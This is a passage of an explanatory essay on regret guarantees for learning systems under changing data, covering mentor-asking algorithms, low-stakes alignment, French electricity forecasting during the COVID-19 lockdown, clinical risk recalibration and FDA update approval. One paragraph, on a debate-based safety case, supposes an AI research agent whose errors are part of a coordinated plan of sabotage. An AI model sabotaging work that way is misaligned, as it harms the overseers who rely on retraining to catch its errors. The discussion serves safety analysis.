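Both papers allow the mentor to be imperfect, but they compare the system only with her. If the doctor's doses carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per patient, her chance of treating a million patients without one is about 0.005%. The regret in the 2024 paper is then at most 0.00005 for any system, even a very dangerous one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

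The mentor also has to answer before the system acts. For Cursor's edit predictor, asking about even 0.1% of requests would require 400,000 human answers a day. Liaw and Plaut point out that a supervisor for every system may be impractical, and they study what a system can do without one if it can safely *abstain*, meaning do nothing. A self-driving car in the fast lane, for example, can't safely abstain. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close to those for which the existing policy works well, and it stops acting on any type of input for which acting has turned out to be harmful. Its regret is sublinear if all inputs come from one fixed distribution, but they leave drifting inputs to future work.

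To ask at the right time, a system needs a reliable measure of similarity. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look similar but are not similar in the relevant sense. The theorem assumes that the system measures similarity perfectly, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call such detection a major open problem.

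### When the right action changes

Both results allow the mix of patients to change over time, even in response to what the system does, although for some classes of policies no type of patient may suddenly become too common. In the catastrophe model, the risks of the actions can also vary from round to round. But the mentor follows one fixed policy throughout, so the theorems cover covariate shift but not concept drift that changes the mentor's answers.

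Suppose the hospital switches to a stronger version of the drug, and the doctor would now reduce the dose for patients with moderately impaired kidneys. The system has records of many similar patients for whom she recommended the standard dose. Because it never discards old answers, it classifies the new patients as familiar and gives them the standard dose without asking her.

The random questions would reveal the change, but slowly. Suppose the version of the algorithm in the 2025 paper has only two candidate policies, the old rule and the new one. Each random question about such a patient reduces the weight of the wrong rule by the same factor, so the new rule needs about as many answers in its favour as it received against it before the switch. If the system had treated 30,000 of these patients correctly before the switch, it would treat roughly another 30,000 incorrectly before the weights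 were equal.

If the hospital told the system about the switch, the system could discard its records and start again. With nine evenly spaced changes, one measurement and a million patients, the added risk in the 2024 formula would then rise from 0.01 to about 0.2. If the hospital doesn't announce the change, the system can't know when to restart, because until it asks, its data are the same as if nothing had changed. A system that rarely asks about familiar patients will therefore probably give the wrong dose before it asks.

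### When errors are small and reversible

A cumulative bound is the right measure for many systems, though not for one that prescribes drugs. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, a shift in the data may cause errors for a while, but retraining corrects them before they add up to much.

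Christiano makes this precise with two numbers, the largest difference that one decision can make ($\rho$) and the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision ($k$). The goal is to keep total loss over $T$ decisions, relative to a system that behaves as intended, on the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. With $k = 100$ and a million decisions, this is $0.1\rho$ per decision. (For convex losses, the bounds for delayed feedback grow only with $\sqrt{k}$, which gives $0.01\rho$.) An average loss of $0.1\rho$ is a tenth of a cent if a bad text suggestion wastes one cent's worth of somebody's time, but €1 million if one decision can cost €10 million. Christiano expects ordinary neural network training to satisfy a bound of this kind but acknowledges that nobody can prove it.

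*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses the same idea to outline an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use. Continued training during deployment is supposed to keep the agent's error rate below a limit. Because the errors could be part of a coordinated plan, the argument assumes that each one is as harmful as possible. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes about ten errors in 10,000 actions, so it is safe only if a disaster would take more than ten bad actions. The paper acknowledges that the argument fails when a few errors can do great harm, because retraining would come too late.

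Some evidence suggests that current agents mostly work in low-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's own AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outside recipients, had irreversible consequences. *Influential Bandits* (2025) similarly argues that although an irreversible option can rule out sublinear regret, such options may not exist in practice, and losses often recover.

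Even if only one action in 1,000 is irreversible, ten million actions include 10,000 irreversible ones. An operator could require human approval for those and rely on a cumulative regret bound for the rest. At two minutes each, the approvals would take about 330 hours. But the system would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and an email with the wrong attachment, for example, looks much like any other email.

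Individually reversible errors can also add up to irreversible harm. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. A cumulative bound would limit this damage only if the recorded loss included it.

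## How have methods with these guarantees done in real use?

Researchers have tried algorithms with regret bounds on real data from electricity grids and hospitals. Electricity demand fits the theorems' assumptions better than hospital data does. Grid operators measure demand continuously, so a forecaster learns the outcome within a day or so and can also score the forecasts it didn't use. The usual losses are convex, and a demand forecast hardly changes how much electricity people use. Limited drift is the difficult assumption, because demand can change abruptly, as it did when governments ordered people to stay at home in March 2020.

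EDF, the main French electricity supplier, forecasts demand with *generalized additive models* (GAMs), which add up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs. These models are usually off by about 1%, but in the first weeks of the French COVID-19 lockdown they were off by about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020, *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*).

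### How aggregation updates its weights

*Online aggregation* treats forecasting models as experts and predicts with their weighted average. Fixed share would shift weight to the models with the smallest losses, but forecasters of electricity demand usually use algorithms that favor models pulling the average toward actual demand.

Suppose demand turns out to be 50 gigawatts. Model A forecast 56 and has a weight of 75%, while model B forecast 42 and has a weight of 25%. The weighted average is 52.5, which is too high. B's error (8) is larger than A's (6), but B gains weight because more weight on B would have lowered the average. With weights of 57% on A and 43% on B, the errors would have cancelled out.

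In its simplest form, the weight of model $k$ in round $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{s<t} g_s\, x_{k,s}\Big)$$

where $x_{k,s}$ is the model's forecast in round $s$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_s$ is the slope of the loss at the combined forecast. For absolute error, $g_s$ is 1 if the combined forecast was too high and −1 if it was too low. With $\eta = 0.02$, this one outcome raises B's weight from 25% to 31%.

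The regret bound for such an algorithm compares it with the best fixed weighted average of the models in hindsight, which can be much better than the best single model. This is static regret, but a fixed average can still follow a change in demand if the models keep learning from new data.

### The French lockdown

Obst and colleagues tested aggregation on recorded French demand. They trained the models on data from 2012 to August 2019 and then replayed the period up to 7 June 2020 in order. Until the lockdown, the combination contained six models: a standard time-series model (ARIMA), a GAM, a GAM with a time-series correction, and three versions that rescale the GAM's curves as new data arrive. From 16 March, they added six more:

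- Two models use a *Kalman filter*, which re-estimates the scaling factors after every observation. Obst and colleagues set these two to expect a large jump in the factors at the start of the lockdown.
- One model starts from the old GAM and adjusts all its parameters with a few dozen gradient steps on recent data.
- Two models borrow from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They apply the changes in Italian demand to the French GAM, and one of them then also learns from French data.
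- "GAM Saturday" treats every day as a Saturday.

At the start of the lockdown, Obst and colleagues reassigned half the weight to the new models by hand. Each new model started with a weight of 1/12, and the old ones shared the other half in proportion to their previous weights. The algorithm adjusted the weights after that.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
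|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Italian changes only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| GAM Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Combination without GAM Saturday | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Combination with GAM Saturday | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

GAM Saturday was the worst single model in the first month, but adding it reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Most other models still overestimated demand, while GAM Saturday underestimated it, like model B in the example. Without it, the combination did worse than the best single model. A regret bound wouldn't have shown that a useful model was missing.

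The Italian model shows that the algorithm can handle a model whose accuracy falls. On the first two days, the Italian model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the ordinary GAM, and the algorithm gave it a large weight. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and the model became much less accurate, but by then the algorithm had shifted most of that weight to models trained on French data.

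Most of the improvement came from having better models to combine. In the first month, the combination's error was 2.29 percentage points lower than the GAM's, and the Kalman filter with a break, used by itself, was 2.10 points lower. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of aggregation, because nobody knew on 16 March which of the twelve models would do best.

The replay also gave the method some advantages that an operator wouldn't have had. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes all the methods look more accurate. They also added GAM Saturday partly because weekdays in the lockdown data had come to resemble Saturdays. An operator could only have guessed this in advance.

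A follow-up study, *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021), tries to make such guesses less important. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest, so the study includes deliberately high and low forecasts, such as those that demand should exceed 5% and 95% of the time, respectively. If demand collapses, the algorithm can shift weight to the low forecasts without relying on a guess like the one about Saturdays. The study builds 11 forecasts for each of 12 French regions and for the whole country, 143 in total. By the $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ formula, going from 12 to 143 forecasts raises the regret bound by only 41%. The study reports that including regional forecasts improved the national one, again in a replay with observed temperatures.

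### Forecasting without hindsight

In a forecasting competition in early 2021, entrants predicted an unnamed city's hourly electricity demand for 30 days, one day at a time. The organisers released the actual demand as the competition went on, so entrants had to forecast without hindsight, although no grid depended on their forecasts. Two of the three leading teams used aggregation, according to *Hierarchical transfer learning*.

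*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes one of these entries, which came third. The organisers found no significant difference between the top three, so the competition shows that aggregation can compete with the best alternatives when nobody yet knows the outcomes, but not that it was better than the remaining team's method.

Ziel dealt with drift mainly through the choice of models. He trained each type of model on eight different stretches of recent data, from four weeks to about three years. Models trained on a short stretch adapt quickly to new habits, while those trained on a long one can draw on data from several winters. For the forecast of 1 February 2021, for example, his procedure selected five models, including two trained on about three years of data, one on seven months and one on under three months. He also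 tested neural networks, but they were less accurate and didn't improve the combination.

In this example, the combination's error was about 10% lower than the best single model's. But Ziel measured this on the same 60 days that he used to choose the five models, so the advantage on new days was probably smaller.

Feedback was slightly late. Each forecast covered the period from 17 to 40 hours ahead, and when it was made, the forecaster didn't yet know that day's demand for 16 of the 24 hours. The weights for those hours were therefore always a day behind, which raises the regret bound by a factor of about 1.4 under Wan and colleagues' formula.

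The forecaster's algorithm has a regret bound, but his competition entry as a whole doesn't, because the theorem doesn't cover other sensible choices he made to win. He picked the models by their past accuracy, smoothed the weights across neighbouring hours and chose some settings ad hoc. He accepts that forcing the hours to share weights sacrifices theoretical optimality, but doing so makes the weights less sensitive to noise.

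### Correcting a clinical risk model

Hospitals use risk models to predict, for example, whether a patient will survive an operation. When treatments or patients change, the predictions often become systematically too high or too low. The simplest remedy is *recalibration*, which keeps the model and corrects its output. The basic version changes one number, the *intercept*, to multiply every patient's odds by the same factor. The adjustment for label shift also multiplies the odds this way, but recalibration takes the factor from known outcomes. Recalibration can also change a second number, the *slope*, to make all predictions more or less extreme.

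Two studies show how much updating a model can help, even without a regret bound. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, predicted whether COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a group of hospitals in New York, would survive for 28 days. Mortality fell from 23% among the patients used to develop and first test the model to 11% among the 25,677 later patients. Without updates, the average gap between predicted and actual survival rates grew to 11.9 percentage points. Recalibrating the model whenever the gap exceeded 3 points in a window of 2,000 patients reduced the average gap to 1.6 points, and correcting only the intercept reduced it to 2.1. The model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed.

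Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared recalibration with refitting the whole model. They used records of 10,948 American lung transplants from 2010 to 2015 and updated the model every quarter, using about 456 patients each time. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

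| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 1 | 0.113 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 |

About 60 patients died per quarter, too few to estimate 15 numbers reliably. Refitting on a single quarter was no better than doing nothing.

Schnellinger and colleagues predicted one-year survival, updating the model on each quarter's patients before testing it on the next quarter's. A hospital couldn't have done this at the time, because it wouldn't have known until 2011 which patients from early 2010 had survived the year. The replay therefore leaves out a delay of about four updates. Levy and colleagues had a shorter delay of 28 days. They compared several updating methods on the same patients, so at most one method could have guided care at the time.

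### Recalibration with a guarantee

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, added regret bounds to this kind of correction. If $s$ is the original model's score, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\theta_0-\theta_1 s)}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the intercept and $\theta_1$ the slope. Their first method, BLR, keeps a probability distribution over both numbers. After each patient's outcome it updates this distribution by Bayes' theorem, and it predicts with the average over all plausible corrections. BLR assumes that the right correction never changes. The second method, MarBLR, assumes that the correction may change with each patient with some probability $\alpha$.

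They define two kinds of regret, both averaged over patients:

- *Type I regret* is how much worse the updated model does than the original model would have done if nobody had changed it. A method that updates too eagerly has high Type I regret.
- *Type II regret* is how much worse it does than the best sequence of corrections in hindsight, with changes only at given times. A method that updates too slowly has high Type II regret.

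The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For BLR with $d$ numbers to estimate and $T$ patients, the bound on Type I regret is of order

$$\frac{d}{T}\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d}\Big)$$

With $d = 2$ and constants set to one, this bound is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000. The original model had an average loss of 0.58 in one of the simulations, so the bound after 500 patients is about 4% of that loss. Few of the bounds discussed so far are this small at such short horizons. This one is small because the method estimates only two numbers, the loss is strongly curved, and the benchmark is fixed. The bound also holds for any sequence of patients and outcomes, including one that an opponent has chosen.

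The guarantee weakens when the benchmark changes over time. MarBLR's bound on Type I regret has an extra term, $d\alpha\log(1+\delta^2T/d)$, where $\delta^2$ sets the expected size of the changes. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta^2 = 0.1$, this term grows from 0.065 after 500 patients to 0.12 after 10,000. BLR avoids this term, but its bound on Type II regret includes the average squared distance between the best fixed correction and the best changing one. If the right correction keeps changing, that distance doesn't fall to zero as more patients arrive.

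Feng and colleagues ran simulations with 500 patients each and compared BLR with two methods whose bounds are too wide to be useful. CumulativeLR refits the correction to all past patients, and Adam is an algorithm for training neural networks. The table shows average losses.

| Simulated setting | Original model | BLR | CumulativeLR | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration, with shifts in two patient groups | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
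| Gradual decay, correction also uses ten patient variables | 0.588 | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| One initial shift, combined with a regularly refitted model | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| Gradual decay, combined with a refitted model that suddenly gets worse | 0.679 | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.650 |

BLR improved on the original model in every row, but CumulativeLR did almost exactly as well. The two methods are similar. The main difference is that BLR averages over plausible corrections instead of using the single best one, which matters most in the first few dozen rounds, when there is little data.

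They also replayed 108,002 admissions to the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted whether doctors would diagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, as they did in 2.6% of the admissions. Diagnoses became rarer over time, so the original model increasingly overestimated the risk.

| Method | Average loss | Calibration index (0 is perfect) | Ranking of patients (1 is perfect) |
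|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.099 | 1.53 | 0.904 |
| Recalibrated with BLR | 0.082 | 0.69 | 0.906 |
| Recalibrated with MarBLR | 0.079 | 0.45 | 0.907 |
| New model refitted regularly, no correction | 0.078 | 0.66 | 0.924 |
| Original and refitted models combined with BLR | 0.071 | 0.43 | 0.924 |

Recalibration corrected the level of the predictions but hardly improved the ranking of patients. The better ranking came from the refitted model, which has no guarantee. Using BLR to combine the refitted model with the original kept the better ranking, improved the calibration and gave the whole system a regret bound. This is probably the best use of a bound in either field, because the operator can use an unproven new model and BLR can return to the old one if the new one fails.

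The guarantee covers only the average over all patients. Feng and colleagues warn that the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, and can also be worse for a particular group. In the simulation with two patient groups, BLR with one correction for all patients had a calibration index of 0.20 for the larger group and 0.66 for the smaller. Controlling Type I regret for each group requires a separate copy of the method for each.

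### When a prediction changes the treatment

A prediction that a patient is likely to die may lead doctors to treat her, and she may survive because of it.

Suppose certain patients have a 40% risk of death without an intensive treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors give the treatment if the predicted risk is above 20%. The original model predicts 40%, so every patient gets the treatment and 10% die. Because the death rate is far below 40%, a recalibration method lowers the prediction until it drops below 20%. The doctors then stop giving the treatment and 40% die, so the prediction rises again and the cycle repeats. If the method learns from all past patients, its prediction settles near 20%, with a third of the patients going untreated. The death rate is then 20%, twice what it was with the original model.

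The regret doesn't reflect any of this, because a prediction of 20% fits the patients who actually came much better than the original model's 40%. Even policy regret wouldn't reveal the problem if the loss measures only predictive accuracy. If the original model had been left in place, it would have predicted 40% while 10% of patients died, for an average loss of 0.55. The recalibrated model has a lower average loss, 0.50, even though twice as many patients die when it is used.

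Feng and colleagues recognise that a model can influence diagnosis and treatment in this way. One remedy is to define the correct answer as what would have happened if the doctor hadn't seen a prediction. The hospital could estimate this by withholding the prediction for a random share of patients. In the example, if doctors treat nobody without a prediction, withholding it from 50 patients would lead to about 15 more deaths. The hospital could instead estimate the untreated risk from existing records, but this requires assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Feng and colleagues say both options need further research.

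Doctors never saw the COPD replay's predictions, which avoids part of the problem but also means the replay can't show what would happen if doctors saw them.

### Approving one update after another

BLR updates a correction automatically, but manufacturers of medical software usually release whole new versions, and someone has to decide whether each is good enough. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show how a series of reasonable decisions can lead to a bad result. They call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials.

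Suppose software is judged on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new version is acceptable if it is better than the current one on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each new version is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures switch roles with each update. Every version is acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures are 1.25 points lower after two approved updates and would be 12.5 points lower after twenty.

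The 2019 study's remedy is to compare each version with every version approved so far and to limit the expected number of bad approvals. This stopped the decline in the simulations, but the proof assumes that the patient population doesn't change. If the ranking of the versions keeps changing, it becomes hard even to define a bad approval, because a version that looks bad this month may be the best next month.

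Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore turns to regret. She considers the standard methods for tracking the best expert too cautious and their bounds too wide at realistic horizons. Her example has ten approval strategies and 50 decision points, and the software can abstain from predicting for a fixed loss of 0.15. The classical formula then guarantees an average loss of at most 0.30, twice the loss from abstaining every time.

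Her own method, L2A, weights several approval strategies, ranging from always abstaining to approving every update immediately, and shifts weight towards those with low losses. It assumes a known limit on how much any version's average loss can change between decision points. In the example, this assumption lets L2A learn almost three times as fast with the same guarantee of 0.30. The guarantee is absolute because the cost of abstaining is known, as with the bank's option of phoning cardholders. But someone has to supply the limit on change, and past data can't confirm it.

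Feng replayed two real datasets because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't yet approved any continuously updating medical software that could have supplied data. The first covered over 40,000 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict deaths in hospital. Approving every quarterly update without any check gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, though this rule has no guarantee under drift. L2A and a simple statistical test of each update both had an average loss of about 0.08. MarkovHedge, which has a guarantee against arbitrary drift, did poorly because it abstained too often. The second dataset consisted of Yelp reviews, and the task was to predict the star rating from the text. The simple test, which also has no guarantee under drift, did best, with L2A close behind.

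These results don't show that blind approval is a good policy. The hospital had anonymised its data by shifting dates at random within a year, which probably smoothed out some sudden changes, and the retrained versions happened to be good. In the simulations, where the drift was sometimes designed to defeat the statistical test, no simple rule did well in every setting, but the version of L2A with twelve strategies matched or beat the best simple rule in all four.

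Both approval studies respond to a discussion paper that the FDA published in 2019. Until then, the agency had approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed updates separately. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over planned changes, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

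The guidance relies on specific changes and on tests with criteria fixed in advance, and it doesn't require a regret bound. Whether a plan prevents bio-creep therefore depends on which earlier version the tests use for comparison. A bound on Type I regret could be useful evidence in such a plan, since it limits the average harm from updating relative to the version the FDA reviewed. It couldn't replace the tests, because it doesn't show that the reviewed version is still good enough.

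### Did the bound or the algorithm do the work?

For the French lockdown, the bound is too loose to explain the result. The models treat each half-hour of the day as a separate series, so the first month has only 31 rounds. With twelve models, the formula $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ allows an average regret of 0.20 on losses between 0 and 1. If demand is about 50 gigawatts and no forecast is off by more than 10 gigawatts, that is 2 gigawatts, or 4% of demand. The ordinary GAM's total error was only 4.83%, so a combination could have stayed within this limit and still been no help to the grid operator. This is only a rough estimate, because the algorithm that Obst and colleagues used has a different bound.

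The theory was still useful in practice, because the same algorithm sets its own learning rates from the models' past performance and nobody had to tune them. On 16 March 2020 there was no data from an earlier lockdown to tune them on, and settings chosen for a normal winter might well have adapted too slowly.

BLR is the only case where the bound itself was used to set up the method. Feng and colleagues used it to choose how far BLR could move from the original model, so that Type I regret would stay below 5% of the original model's loss in most of their tests. CumulativeLR predicted about as well but couldn't have guaranteed such a limit in advance. Updating helped in the replay, so the results don't show whether the limit was needed. The limit would have mattered if updating had made the predictions worse, which can easily happen when a hospital refits 15 numbers on 60 deaths.
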